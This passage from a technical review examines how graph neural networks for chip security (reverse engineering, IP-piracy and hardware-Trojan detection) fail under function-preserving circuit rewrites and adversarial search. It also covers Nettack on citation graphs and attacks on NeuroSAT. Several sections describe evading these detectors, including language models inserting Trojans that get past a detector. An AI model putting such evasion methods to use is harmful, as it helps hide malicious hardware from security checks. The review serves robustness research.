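Zhao and Shamsi also tried adding features that depend on what the gates compute. The most successful was signal probability, the chance that a wire carries a 1 when every input to the circuit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An AND gate fed by two independent inputs outputs 1 with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. A De Morgan rewrite replaces the AND gate with a NOR gate (an OR with its output inverted) that has an inverter on each input, but the output is still 1 with probability ¼.

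However, signal probability reduces a wire's function to a single number, so different functions can have the same value. XOR and XNOR gates with independent inputs both output 1 half of the time, and so does the lowest sum bit of an adder. Rewriting also creates new wires, whose signal probabilities may not have occurred at that place in the training circuits. For example, if a wire carries a 1 with probability p, an inverter placed on it outputs 1 with probability 1 − p.

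Exact signal probabilities are very hard to compute in large circuits. One can estimate them by simulating many random inputs or by treating the inputs of each gate as independent. The second method is fast but sometimes wrong. For a AND (NOT a), it gives ¼, although the output is always 0.

The other functional features use cuts. A cut is a connected piece of circuit that ends at a given gate, together with the wires that feed it. In (a AND b) AND c, the last gate has one cut with two inputs, (a AND b) and c, and another with three inputs, a, b and c. Zhao and Shamsi took the three smallest cuts of each gate, with at most four inputs each, and gave the network either their truth tables or their NPN classes. Two functions are in the same NPN class if reordering the inputs, or inverting inputs or the output, turns one into the other. AND, OR, NAND and NOR therefore belong to one class, and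 a De Morgan rewrite cannot move a gate out of it.

The following table compares the features when each is added to the gate type and GNN-RE's features. "Global" signal probability is computed from the circuit's inputs, the "local" version from a limited stretch of circuit behind the gate, and the "cut" version from the inputs of the gate's three smallest cuts.

| Added feature | Original circuits | 10% rewritten | 20% rewritten | 90% rewritten |
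|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 80.8% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| Global signal probability | 87.1% | 86.6% | 78.3% | 48.9% |
| Local signal probability | 89.5% | 82.1% | 73.2% | 49.3% |
| Cut signal probability | 89.4% | 80.6% | 69.8% | 41.6% |
| Truth tables | 87.9% | 75.5% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| NPN classes | 89.6% | 64.5% | 69.3% | 37.3% |

Global signal probability almost eliminated the loss at the 10% level but lowered accuracy on the original circuits by three points. At the 90% level, it recovered only six of the 48 points lost. It raised the number of correct labels per 100 original gates at that level from about 90 to about 104. Since this exceeds 100, the network must have labelled at least some of the added gates correctly.

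Truth tables and NPN classes made the network perform worse on rewritten circuits, which surprised Zhao and Shamsi. They suspect the cause is the order of the cuts, which is somewhat arbitrary, whereas each position in a neural network's input should have a fixed meaning. The order of wires within a truth table causes a similar problem. For a AND (NOT b), with a as the first input, the outputs for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 0, 1 and 0. With b first, the same circuit gives 0, 1, 0 and 0. NPN classes remove the problem of wire order but not that of cut order.

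Rewriting can also change which cuts are the smallest. An AND gate with inputs a and b normally has one two-input cut, which leaves two of its three places for larger cuts that describe more of the circuit. After a De Morgan rewrite, a cut can take each input before or after its inverter, so there are four two-input cuts. If the inverters survive the clean-up, these small cuts fill all three places, and the network loses the information from the larger ones. The encoding may have done further harm. Zhao and Shamsi represented each truth table or NPN class by its position in a list, so the network receives similar values for classes 40 and 41 even if their functions are unrelated.

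The poor results are therefore better evidence about how the features were encoded than about whether functional information helps. Some of the numbers are also erratic. With gate types and NPN classes alone, accuracy was 64.4% at the 10% level, 26.7% at 20% and 38.1% at 40%. Zhao and Shamsi do not report how much results varied between training runs, so differences of a point or two, such as the one between global and local signal probability at 90%, mean little.

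### Training on rewritten circuits

Zhao and Shamsi's other remedy was to include rewritten circuits in training. They first trained and tested a separate network at each rewriting level. Accuracy was lowest for circuits with a middling share of rewritten gates and higher at both ends, whereas it had declined steadily for the networks trained only on original circuits. Much of that decline must have come from unfamiliarity with the rewrites, since heavily rewritten circuits were not the hardest once the network had trained on them.

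Zhao and Shamsi suggest that half-rewritten circuits are hardest because they are the most irregular. For example, an 8-bit XOR can be made of eight XOR gates. If none or all of them are rewritten, the eight bits look alike. If four are rewritten, there are 70 ways to choose which four, and a network has to recognise all of them as the same operation. Rewriting every gate by the same rule is more like switching to a different library, which replaces one regular pattern with another.

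The best results came from training on several levels together, for example on the original circuits plus those with 10% and 20% of their gates rewritten. With gate types alone, accuracy was still poor at high rewriting levels. With signal probability, it seemed to improve as the training set included more heavily rewritten circuits. The two remedies worked better together, perhaps because signal probability gave the network a stable feature to learn from across the varied examples. All these experiments used the same few rewriting rules for the training and test circuits, so the results do not show whether the network would stay accurate under a rule absent from training.

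How efficiently rewriting half of the gates hides a design depends on which features the analyst's network uses. Zhao and Shamsi measured efficiency by dividing the loss of accuracy by the growth in gate count. They found the highest ratio at the 40% level, but they used the most accurate feature set at each level, which at 10% includes signal probability. For the network with only gate types and GNN-RE's features, the ratio is highest at 10% and declines at higher levels.

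These results may not fully apply to real chips, because the experiment used one small network and randomly generated designs of a few operations each. Preserving the wires between operations also kept Yosys from optimising across them, as a synthesis tool normally would. The rewrites changed single gates by elementary rules, whereas synthesis tools often replace whole groups of gates. Even at the 10% level, the rewrites enlarged the circuit by about 11%, which ordinary synthesis tries to avoid. An analyst might undo some of the damage by running a synthesis tool on the netlist before giving it to the network, but Zhao and Shamsi did not test this. They also chose the gates at random, so their figures may understate the harm from rewrites found by searching for ones that mislead a network.

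### Changing the design, the library or the tool

A more realistic test would train a network on netlists from one synthesis flow and test it on netlists that a different tool, setting or gate library produced from the same source code. *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026) lists such shifts among the open challenges for GNNs in chip design. *CircuitGate* (2026) applies four function-preserving synthesis transformations to 20 test circuits, but it measures how similar a network's vectors remain, not how many of the network's labels stay correct.

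GNN-RE lost about four points of accuracy when Cai and colleagues changed only the design of the circuits. This is a small loss compared with those in Zhao and Shamsi's study, even though a Wallace-tree multiplier, which adds its partial products in a tree, has a very different layout from one that adds them row by row. The average F1 score across classes, which weights all classes equally, fell only from 90.15% to 89.63%. The extra errors may have been mostly in the classes with the most gates, though the new designs could also have changed the mix of gates in the test.

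More varied training designs helped. Cai and colleagues had a language model generate several versions of each circuit and rank them by how much their architectures differed. Trained on the most distinctive versions, GNN-RE reached 94.45% accuracy and an average F1 score of 93.79% on the redesigned circuits. The training set had as many circuits as before, but they contained more gates.

Changing the library can matter more. In *GROOT*, Thorat, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a GNN to find certain functions inside multipliers, so that a verification program could simplify the circuit algebraically. These functions include XOR and majority, which outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. They trained the network on an 8-bit multiplier and tested it on larger ones. On circuits made only of AND gates and inverters, its accuracy was 99.94% at 32 bits and 100% at 128 bits and above.

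Thorat and colleagues report accuracy of more than 76% for multipliers built from a 7-nanometre library with 161 types of cell, and 71.82% for a 64-bit multiplier mapped to an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can configure after manufacture. In both cases the training circuit was mapped in the same way as the test circuits, so an unfamiliar library cannot explain the lower accuracy. Mapping apparently made the functions harder to recognise, or left an 8-bit example with too few of the patterns found in larger circuits. Part of the loss with the 7-nanometre library may come from splitting the graphs into pieces to save memory.

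Training on a 64-bit FPGA multiplier instead of an 8-bit one raised accuracy on the 64-bit multiplier to 90.8%. This supports the idea that the 8-bit training circuit was too limited. But if Thorat and colleagues trained and tested on the same 64-bit circuit, 90.8% measures only how well the network fit that circuit.

### Trojan detectors under small changes

A detector can be accurate on a standard test and still be unstable. Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2026), in *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists*, trained a two-layer GCN that classified every gate in its Trojan test set correctly. They then made small changes to the gates' feature vectors. The network's output was about four times as sensitive to these changes for Trojan gates as for clean ones. However, the changes need not correspond to any possible circuit. For example, a feature that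 counts wires might go from 2 to 2.3, which no rewrite could produce. The experiment therefore measures general fragility, and its results may not carry over to equivalent circuits.

Older methods may be even more fragile. In *Robust Hardware Trojan Detection*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared conventional machine learning, which uses hand-designed features of the netlist, with graph learning. After small modifications to the test circuits, recall (the share of Trojans detected) fell by an average of 52.35% with the conventional method and 7.29% with the graph-based one. This may be because a small edit can shift a hand-designed feature past a decision threshold, while a GNN combines information from many gates.

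The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about rewriting. First, a detector could keep its recall high by flagging too many gates. Second, Hong and colleagues list "gate modification attack" among their keywords, and *R-HTDetector* (2022) uses that term for changing a few of a Trojan's gates, without requiring the modified Trojan to be functionally equivalent to the original. Still, the conventional detectors lost far more recall, which makes it doubtful that sensitivity to small structural changes is a special weakness of GNNs.

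## How much worse is rewriting chosen to mislead the network?

Zhao and Shamsi randomly chose which gates to rewrite. Someone who wants the network to fail can instead try many rewrites of one circuit, check the network's answer each time, and keep one it gets wrong. Machine-learning researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

### Searching among equivalent circuits

Gohil and colleagues set out the usual assumptions in AttackGNN, their attack on the classifiers described earlier. The attacker may be a thief or, in OMLA's case, the chip's owner. The network is already trained, and the attacker cannot change its parameters or training data, which rules out backdoors. The attacker also cannot look inside the network, but can submit circuits and read the labels or scores it returns. The attacker may change a circuit in any way that preserves its function and obeys the design rules.

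These conditions exclude most attacks developed for other kinds of graph, which add or remove nodes and edges. *R-HTDetector* warns that such edits may destroy a circuit's function. In an example from Gohil and colleagues, adding a single edge to a one-bit adder changes its function and connects two outputs to the same gate input, which the design rules forbid. The attacker also cannot alter the gates' feature vectors directly, because the attacker submits a circuit and the features are derived from it.

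Write E(C) for the set of circuits equivalent to C, and A(C′) for the network's accuracy on a circuit C′. An experiment with random rewrites estimates the average of A over some part of E(C). An attacker looks for the minimum:

min A(C′) over all C′ in E(C)

E(C) is far too large to search completely, so the true minimum may be lower than anything the attacker finds. A successful attack therefore proves that a network is fragile, but the network may still be fragile if the attack fails.

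A network's average accuracy over rewrites can be much higher than its accuracy on the worst one. If 1% of random rewrites mislead a network and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 95% for k = 300. An attacker could therefore probably mislead the network just by trying a few hundred random rewrites.

### Small replacements inside a Trojan

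Nozawa, Hasegawa and colleagues attacked a Trojan detector in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Hardware-Trojan Detection at Gate-Level Netlists* (2021), before anyone had attacked one that used a GNN. Their detector was an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers that classified each wire from 51 hand-designed features, such as the number of gate inputs a few levels away and the distance to the nearest storage element. Like GNN-RE's starting vectors, these features describe local structure.

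Nozawa and colleagues changed only the Trojan, because the designer of the rest of the circuit would probably notice changes there. They used a short list of gate replacements, each equivalent to the original by a simple logical identity. Their search tried each replacement at every suitable Trojan gate and kept the change with the best score, then repeated this up to three times. The score rewarded errors by the detector and penalised extra gates and longer signal paths. Computing it requires the network's raw output values, and Nozawa and colleagues describe the assumption that an attacker can see them as pessimistic.

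They tested the attack on three small serial-port circuits with about 320 wires each. For each test, they trained the detector on the other 14 benchmark circuits. The table shows the share of Trojan wires the detector found. The counts are calculated from the percentages and the number of wires.

| Circuit | Original Trojan | After three replacements |
|---|---|---|
| RS232-T1000 | 94.44% (34 of 36) | 64.29% (27 of 42) |
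| RS232-T1200 | 97.06% (33 of 34) | 75.00% (30 of 40) |
| RS232-T1300 | 100% (29 of 29) | 74.29% (26 of 35) |

The largest drop is 30.15 percentage points, in RS232-T1000. Each attack added six gates, and the new wires count as Trojan wires, which accounts for part of the loss. But if the detector had missed all six new wires and still found the 34 it found before, its score would have been 81%. It must therefore have missed at least seven wires that it had previously detected.

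On RS232-T1300, inserting a pair of inverters on a single wire reduced detection to 70.97% (22 of 31 wires), a larger drop than three edits caused. The inverters increase the distances that the features measure, but an analyst could remove the inverters by resynthesising the circuit.

The search could have lowered detection further if it had ignored side effects on the circuit. One alternative for the third replacement in RS232-T1000 would have lowered detection to 54.76%, but the search rejected it because it lengthened the signal path. Even so, none of the three Trojans came close to escaping detection entirely, and a detector that flags 27 of 42 Trojan wires still directs an engineer to the Trojan, provided it doesn't raise many false alarms.

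### Rebuilding the whole circuit

AttackGNN uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program chooses which types of gate a synthesis tool may use, and the tool rebuilds the whole circuit from them. The program earns a higher reward when the target GNN does worse. Gohil and colleagues took about 12 hours to train a single program against four GNNs.

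An earlier version of the program could choose only the order of standard synthesis steps, not which gate types to allow. It misled GNN4IP on some of the circuits the detector had trained on, but for most of them GNN4IP still rated the rewritten circuit as similar to the original. When the program could also restrict the gate types, it soon learned to mislead the detector. GNN4IP therefore seems to tolerate a fair amount of rearrangement but to depend heavily on a circuit's gate types. This fits the shortcut account, although restricting gate types also changes the wiring.

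The meaning of "success" differed from one target to the next:

| Target | Circuits attacked | Criterion for success |
|---|---|---|
| GNN4IP | 31 circuits from its own training set | Similarity between the original and its rewritten copy below 0 |
| TrojanSAINT | 16 circuits with Trojans | Mean of the true positive and true negative rates below 50% |
| GNN-RE | 24 circuits from its own training set | At most 25% of gates labelled correctly |
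| OMLA | 3,996 locked versions of four benchmark circuits | 50% to 55% of key bits correct |

Gohil and colleagues report a 100% success rate for every target, meaning that they found at least one misleading version of each circuit (for OMLA, of each of the four benchmarks), not that every rewrite misled the network. The share of attempts that succeeded would be a better measure of how common misleading versions are, but they report it only for GNN4IP, in a comparison of two ways of rewarding the program. The better one succeeded in 89% of attempts.

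The results for GNN4IP and GNN-RE are more striking because the tests used training circuits. A network usually does best on examples it has trained on, and these failures cannot be due to a circuit's function being new to the network.

For GNN-RE and OMLA, the criteria require performance close to chance. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for GNN-RE, which has five classes, and 50% of the time for OMLA, which predicts key bits. TrojanSAINT's criterion is harder to interpret. A detector that finds 90% of the Trojan gates but also flags 95% of the clean ones scores (90 + 5)/2 = 47.5%, so the attack counts as a success even though the detector has flagged most of the Trojan. A detector that flags no gates at all scores exactly 50%, so the attack narrowly fails the criterion even though the Trojan is perfectly hidden.

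The attacks on TrojanSAINT and GNN-RE involved little searching, with only one round of synthesis per attempt and a choice of ten restrictions on gate types. An ordinary change of gate library might have a similar effect, although a company would not pick the most damaging option. These two results therefore also suggest how well the networks would perform on circuits from an unfamiliar synthesis flow, which the experiments with random rewriting did not cover.

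Gohil and colleagues also tried the attack in two more realistic cases. In the first, they hid a Trojan in a circuit for AES, a widely used encryption standard, and produced ten versions on which TrojanSAINT scored 50% or less. If this attack also used one round of synthesis, all ten restrictions worked. The Trojan leaks the secret key after 2¹²⁸ encryptions, more than any chip could perform in the lifetime of the universe, so this case is more a test of the detector than a practical attack.

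In the second case, Gohil and colleagues looked for the opposite error, where the network labels unrelated designs as copies. After an hour of training, they had more than 100 rewritten versions of a MIPS processor that GNN4IP labelled as copies of Ibex, an unrelated processor, and more than 100 rewritten versions of Ibex that it labelled as copies of the MIPS design. Rewriting could therefore also lead to false accusations of piracy. However, they do not report how the networks scored the unmodified AES circuit or the two original processors, so some of these errors may have existed before any rewriting.

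### Rewriting selected regions

NetDeTox, the attack by Wang and colleagues, rewrites parts of a circuit instead of rebuilding all of it. A reinforcement-learning program picks promising gates. A language model then selects a few of them, along with how much of the surrounding circuit to rewrite and which types of gate to use. The attacker submits the rewritten circuit to the target GNN and uses the GNN's score and the circuit's new area to guide the next round.

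Wang and colleagues ran the attack with six language models on the circuits that Gohil and colleagues had used. They counted a similarity of 0 or less as success against GNN4IP, accuracy of 25% or less against GNN-RE, and accuracy of about 50% against OMLA. A case is one circuit attacked with one language model.

| Target | Successful cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GNN4IP | 168 of 186 | 90.3% |
| GNN-RE | 141 of 144 | 97.9% |
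| OMLA | 23 of 24 | 95.8% |

These rates are lower than AttackGNN's 100%, but they come from a stricter test. AttackGNN counted a circuit as a success if it found one misleading version, while NetDeTox scored each of its six language models separately on every circuit. The models failed 18 times in total against GNN4IP, so all six can have failed on at most three circuits. At least 28 of the 31 circuits therefore had a misleading version.

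The attack also needed few queries. Depending on the language model, it averaged 9 to 24 queries per circuit against GNN4IP, 11 to 24 against OMLA, and 16 to 122 against GNN-RE. A limit on how often a user can query a detector would therefore have to be very strict to stop the attack.

In the worst case, GNN-RE's accuracy fell from 100% to 4.9%. If the unfamiliar gates had only made the network guess at random among five equally likely classes, about 20% of its labels should still have been right. The lower accuracy suggests that the rewrite pushed many gates towards the same wrong class. But the classes are not equally common, and the search selects for low accuracy, so a list of the wrong labels would be better evidence.

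The attack worked best against OMLA when it rewrote a few levels of logic around each selected gate, and against GNN-RE when it rewrote regions at least a dozen levels deep. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much context each network uses. OMLA receives only the gates within a fixed number of hops of each key-controlled gate, as the survey *Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also describes. Its training used at most three hops, so a local rewrite can replace its entire input.

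### How large are the successful rewrites?

In image recognition, an adversarial example is usually so close to the original that a person sees no difference. Wang and colleagues similarly state that even small-scale edits can mislead GNNs, but they do not report how many gates their attack changed. Instead, they report area overhead, the percentage by which a rewrite increases the circuit's size, measured for both attacks after mapping the circuits to the same 45-nanometre gate library.

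| Attack | Target | Change in area | Cases in which area more than doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackGNN | GNN4IP | +9% to +128% | 6 of 31 |
| AttackGNN | GNN-RE | +54% to +113% | 1 of 24 |
| AttackGNN | OMLA | +51% to +122% | 1 of 4 |
| NetDeTox | GNN4IP | −27% to +229% | 41 of 186 |
| NetDeTox | GNN-RE | −3% to +93% | 0 of 144 |
| NetDeTox | OMLA | +9% to +144% | 5 of 24 |

If a rewrite doubles a circuit's area, at least half of the new circuit must be new or changed, so the rewrite is large. The extra area also reduces what a thief gains from a stolen design, and an owner who wants to defeat OMLA has to pay for it on every chip. LLMPirate, an earlier attack that used language models against GNN4IP, had an even higher overhead, increasing the number of gates by more than 200% according to Wang and colleagues.

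However, a rewrite can replace every gate in a circuit without changing its area, so a small change in area does not show that the edit was small. Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that their changes can affect the entire graph, even though some of their circuits grew by only about 10%.

Wang and colleagues claim that area shrank in 41.9% of GNN4IP cases, but their figures for individual cases show a reduction in only 47 of 186, or 25%. The higher percentage matches the share of circuits (13 of 31) for which at least one of the six language models produced a smaller version. Twelve of those 13 circuits are versions of one benchmark, c880. The circuits that shrank were not fully optimised to begin with, so an attacker may find fewer such savings in a commercial design.

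The increase in area depended heavily on the choice of language model. In attacks on GNN4IP, the average increase was 37% with DeepSeek-V3 and 75% with GPT-5, compared with 62% for the older AttackGNN method. The NetDeTox paper highlights a 25.44-point improvement over AttackGNN, but that figure is for DeepSeek-V3, the best of the six models.

The results for GNN-RE are the best evidence that rewriting can be damaging without adding much area. In 59 of the 144 cases, the circuit's area grew by less than 10% or shrank. Only three of the 144 rewrites failed to bring accuracy down to 25%, so at least 56 of those 59 succeeded. In Zhao and Shamsi's experiment, random rewriting that added 11% more gates left a network with similar features at 80.8% accuracy. The two studies used different networks and circuits, and extra gates are not quite the same as extra area, but these differences are unlikely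 to explain such a wide gap. Rewriting chosen to mislead the network seems to do several times as much harm as random rewriting that enlarges the circuit by a similar amount.

It is less clear how much of this harm comes from guided search. Zhao and Shamsi changed single gates by two rules, whereas NetDeTox rebuilds whole regions from a different set of gates, which might lower accuracy even if it chose the regions at random. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on one OMLA benchmark. The language model alone was about as effective as the full method but increased the area by 42.26% instead of 20.73%, and reinforcement learning alone left OMLA's accuracy at 56.10%. The comparison didn't include a random search with the same gates and number of attempts, so it doesn't show how much the guidance contributes.

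The clearest evidence about small edits comes from Nozawa and colleagues, who replaced three gates and added six in a circuit with about 320 wires. However, the edits were not small relative to the Trojan, which grew by about a sixth, and the detector was not a GNN. The evidence on GNNs in hardware security comes from whole-circuit synthesis and rewrites of unknown extent. Measuring how sensitive these GNNs are to a few edits would require an attack with a strict limit on the number of changed gates.

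All these results also depend on the rewritten circuits being equivalent to the originals. An equivalence checker can test this by giving both circuits the same inputs, joining each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, and searching for an input that makes any XOR gate output 1. If no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. Nozawa and colleagues hardly needed a checker because each of their replacements follows from an elementary identity. Gohil and colleagues relied on the synthesis tool to preserve the function and do not describe a separate check. This is reasonable for mature tools, but a check would have ruled out errors introduced when files were converted between programs. NetDeTox rejects any rewrite that changes the circuit's function, though Wang and colleagues do not name the method they used to detect such changes.

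### Trojan detectors that fail without a rewrite

AttackGNN's rewritten circuits misled four of the five classifiers. Its summary of results also lists a 100% success rate against the fifth, GNN4TJ, which labels a whole design as clean or infected, but Gohil and colleagues did not attack that detector with rewritten circuits. They first tested the trained model released by GNN4TJ's developers, using 19 infected circuits and 15 clean ones. It labelled all 34 as infected, an accuracy of 55.88%, even though nine of the clean circuits came from its own training set.

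A detector that labels every circuit "infected" would also flag any rewritten Trojan, so there was no point in attacking it. The fault may lie in the released model rather than the method, since Alrahis and Sinanoglu got accuracies of 80% to 87.5% when they trained GNN4TJ themselves.

Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanGYM*, gave GNN4TJ 14 infected designs that language models had written for an earlier project called GHOST. GNN4TJ labelled nine as clean and did not finish analysing the other five within four hours, whereas in another test it flagged everything. Its performance evidently depends a great deal on which trained copy researchers use and which circuits they give it.

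To build a better detector, Sreekumar and colleagues took 884 clean designs and had a language model insert four types of Trojan into each, which gave 3,536 infected designs. The four types change the circuit's results, leak information, block its operation or waste power. A single GNN trained on all these designs still found none of the 14 GHOST Trojans, even though four-fifths of its training designs were infected. They then trained four GNNs, one for each type of Trojan, and counted a design as infected if any of them flagged it. Together, the four GNNs found seven of the 14. Excluding the Trojans that change results, which the GNNs could hardly distinguish from clean designs, they found six of ten.

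More varied training data was therefore not enough by itself, but dividing the task by type of Trojan helped. However, each of the four detectors can raise a false alarm, and Sreekumar and colleagues do not report how many clean designs the combination flagged, which is an important omission given the GNN4TJ test by Gohil and colleagues.

TrojanGYM then attacks the improved detector. A language model inserts a Trojan into the RTL code of a memory, an encryption circuit or a serial port. If the detector flags the design, the model receives the detector's scores and tries again, up to four attempts. In the January 2026 version of the paper, three language models each attempted four types of Trojan in the three designs, and 22 of the 36 combinations (61.11%) evaded detection. The headline figure of 83.33%, or ten out of 12, counts only the best language model for each combination of design and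 Trojan type.

Nine of the 14 combinations that failed never produced code that compiled, so the detector had nothing to examine. It examined at least one design from each of the remaining 27 combinations, and 22 of those eventually got past it. Ten of the 22 did so on the first attempt, before the language model had received any feedback. Nearly half of the successes therefore required no search and are explained by the detector's weakness on new Trojans.

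TrojanGYM provides little evidence about function-preserving rewriting, because each attempt can produce a new Trojan with a different trigger or effect. A detector that flags the first version and misses the second may have failed because the malicious behaviour changed, rather than because the same behaviour was implemented differently. The experiment is a better test of whether a detector trained on a narrow set of Trojans can recognise others. Sreekumar and colleagues call the Trojans functionally correct, but the validation step they describe checks only that the code compiles. Some of the undetected designs may therefore contain Trojans that do not work, or may no longer perform their normal function.

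## Do graph neural networks outside hardware fail in the same way?

Small changes to a graph can also mislead GNNs that sort scientific papers by topic, solve logic problems or plan routes. This is the same failure only if the correct answer stays the same after the change. A rewritten adder is still an adder, so a network that stops recognising it has made a mistake. When a citation graph is changed, the correct topic for a paper may change too.

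### Attacks on citation graphs

In a citation graph, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A GNN reads which words occur in each abstract and predicts the paper's topic. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presents Nettack, an attack designed to make the network get one chosen paper's topic wrong. Nettack adds or removes citations and words one at a time, always making the change that most favours a wrong topic according to a simplified version of the network.

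Zügner and colleagues allowed d + 2 changes for a paper with d neighbours. To keep the changes from being noticed, they also required the distribution of neighbour counts across the graph to stay almost the same, and Nettack could add a word only if it often occurred alongside words already in the abstract.

When a GCN was retrained on each altered graph, its accuracy on the targeted papers in Cora-ML, a graph of 2,810 papers, fell from 90% to 1%. Its accuracy on targeted nodes fell from 88% to 2% in a second citation graph and from 93% to 6% in a graph of political blogs. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes did less damage, leaving accuracies of 61%, 60% and 36% respectively.

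None of Nettack's limits ensures that a node's true label stays the same. If a paper has two neighbours, four changes are enough to replace both citations with citations to papers on another topic. Preserving the distribution of neighbour counts doesn't help much either, because, as Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, someone could rewire a whole graph by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges without changing any node's number of neighbours. If a network's prediction changes after such edits, the new prediction may be correct for the edited graph.

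Gosch and colleagues treat the true label as the class that is most likely given the graph, because the graph is all the network receives and even a perfect classifier would have to rely on it. A false citation can therefore change the true label even though it does not change what the paper is about. By this standard, the network is not at fault when an edit destroys or reverses the evidence, just as OMLA is not at fault when a rewrite removes every trace of the key.

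### Over-robustness

Let f be the network, g a reference classifier that always picks the most likely class, G the original graph and G′ the altered one. For a given node, G′ is a real adversarial example if

f(G) = g(G), g(G′) = g(G) and f(G′) ≠ g(G′).

The middle condition requires the true label to survive. Gosch and colleagues also define the opposite error, which they call over-robustness. The true label changes, but the network keeps its old answer:

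f(G) = g(G), g(G′) ≠ g(G) and f(G′) = f(G).

For real graphs g is usually unavailable, so they generated graphs from a known formula and calculated g exactly. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes have a 0.63% chance of being connected if they are in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they are not. This gives each node about four neighbours, about three of them from its own class, which matches the averages in Cora.

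A few added edges can change a node's most likely class. Each neighbour in class A multiplies the odds that a node belongs to A by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, and each neighbour in class B divides them by 4.2. If a node has three neighbours in A and one in B, and its own features are uninformative, the odds are 4.2² to 1, or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. Adding two edges to B makes the odds even, and adding a third makes B more likely.

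Features make the label more stable. In the table, K is the distance between the two classes' average features, in standard deviations. The last three columns give the share of test nodes whose true label changed when Gosch and colleagues connected them to nodes of the other class.

| K | Best possible accuracy without edges | Best possible accuracy with edges | 1 added edge | 3 added edges | d + 2 added edges |
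|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 58.5% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

The last column uses Nettack's budget. Where edges matter to the classification, that budget is large enough to change the true label of most nodes. Nettack's own successes may still be genuine, because it often makes fewer changes and selects them differently. In the experiments of Zügner and colleagues, about three changes were enough on average to make the simplified network misclassify a node. But changing three edges also changed a sizeable share of the true labels in the synthetic graphs.

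Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness by counting the edge changes a prediction survived and calculating what fraction came after the true label had changed. For a GCN at K = 0.5, this fraction was 30.3% when they connected nodes to the most similar-looking members of the other class and 11.4% when they used Nettack. All the GNNs they tested were over-robust to some degree, but they also had real adversarial examples, so their fragility is not an artefact of the definition.

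The usual measure of robustness can mislead. A network that ignores edges appears perfectly robust because no change of edges can alter its answer, yet at K = 0.1 about 43% of that robustness was over-robustness. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, lowered the GCN's over-robust share at K = 0.5 from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy.

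On the real Cora-ML graph, the typical paper with a single neighbour kept its predicted topic even after more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness here too, but had no reference classifier to confirm it.

Later research has often kept the older definition. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) calls a network robust at a node if no permitted change alters its prediction, regardless of the true label, so a network that gives every node the same class would count as robust. Nettack also remains a standard test, used in both *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) and *GJDNet* (2026). *GJDNet* reports that a GCN's accuracy on Cora drops sharply beyond two changes. If Cora behaves like the synthetic graphs, some of the true labels would also have changed by then, so part of the drop may be justified.

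Tests of circuit classifiers have the opposite gap. They check whether a prediction stays the same when a circuit is rewritten without changing its function, but not whether it changes when the function changes. An experimenter could alter one gate so that an adder no longer adds, confirm with an equivalence checker that the function has changed, and see whether the network still labels the circuit "adder". GNN-RE learned almost as well from circuits whose function had not been verified, which suggests that it might keep the label.

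### Logic problems with known answers

Solving a satisfiability problem means deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables of a logical formula makes it true. An equivalence checker solves such a problem when it searches for an input on which two circuits differ. The formula is usually a set of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is an OR of literals, which are variables or their negations.

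In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) attacked NeuroSAT, a GNN that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. NeuroSAT reads the formula as a graph with a node for each clause and each literal, and an edge from each clause to the literals it contains. Its training formulas come in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differ by a single clause, so crude features such as the number of clauses are of little use for predicting satisfiability.

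Geisler and colleagues changed the formulas in ways that provably preserve whether each one is satisfiable. If a formula is satisfiable and they know one solution, they can add or delete any literals as long as each clause keeps at least one literal that the solution makes true. If it is unsatisfiable, they can delete literals without emptying a clause, which only makes the formula harder to satisfy, or add clauses, since the original contradiction remains.

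These changes differ from circuit rewrites because they preserve only whether the formula is satisfiable. For example, (a OR b) AND (b OR c) is true whenever b = 1. Deleting a from the first clause leaves b AND (b OR c), which is still satisfiable with b = 1. But a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 satisfies only the original, so as circuits the two formulas would compute different functions.

The attack could change 5% of the literals or add 25% more clauses. It used the network's gradients, which show how each change would affect the output. The circuit attackers had less information because they saw only labels or scores.

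| Variables per formula | Accuracy on original formulas | After random changes | After chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 | 89.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| 50 to 100 | 81.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |

Half the formulas are satisfiable, so always answering "unsatisfiable" would score 50%. The network made far more errors on satisfiable formulas, where accuracy fell below 20%, than on unsatisfiable ones, where deleting literals caused errors in about 30% of cases. Geisler and colleagues had to change only 0.2% of the literals to push accuracy on satisfiable formulas below 50%.

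Random changes did almost no harm. For satisfiable formulas at the 5% budget, it took an average of 9,532 random attempts to match the damage of one deliberately chosen perturbation. The true average may be higher because Geisler and colleagues stopped counting at 20,000. In Zhao and Shamsi's circuits, by contrast, rewriting a random tenth of the gates was enough to reduce performance by about ten percentage points.

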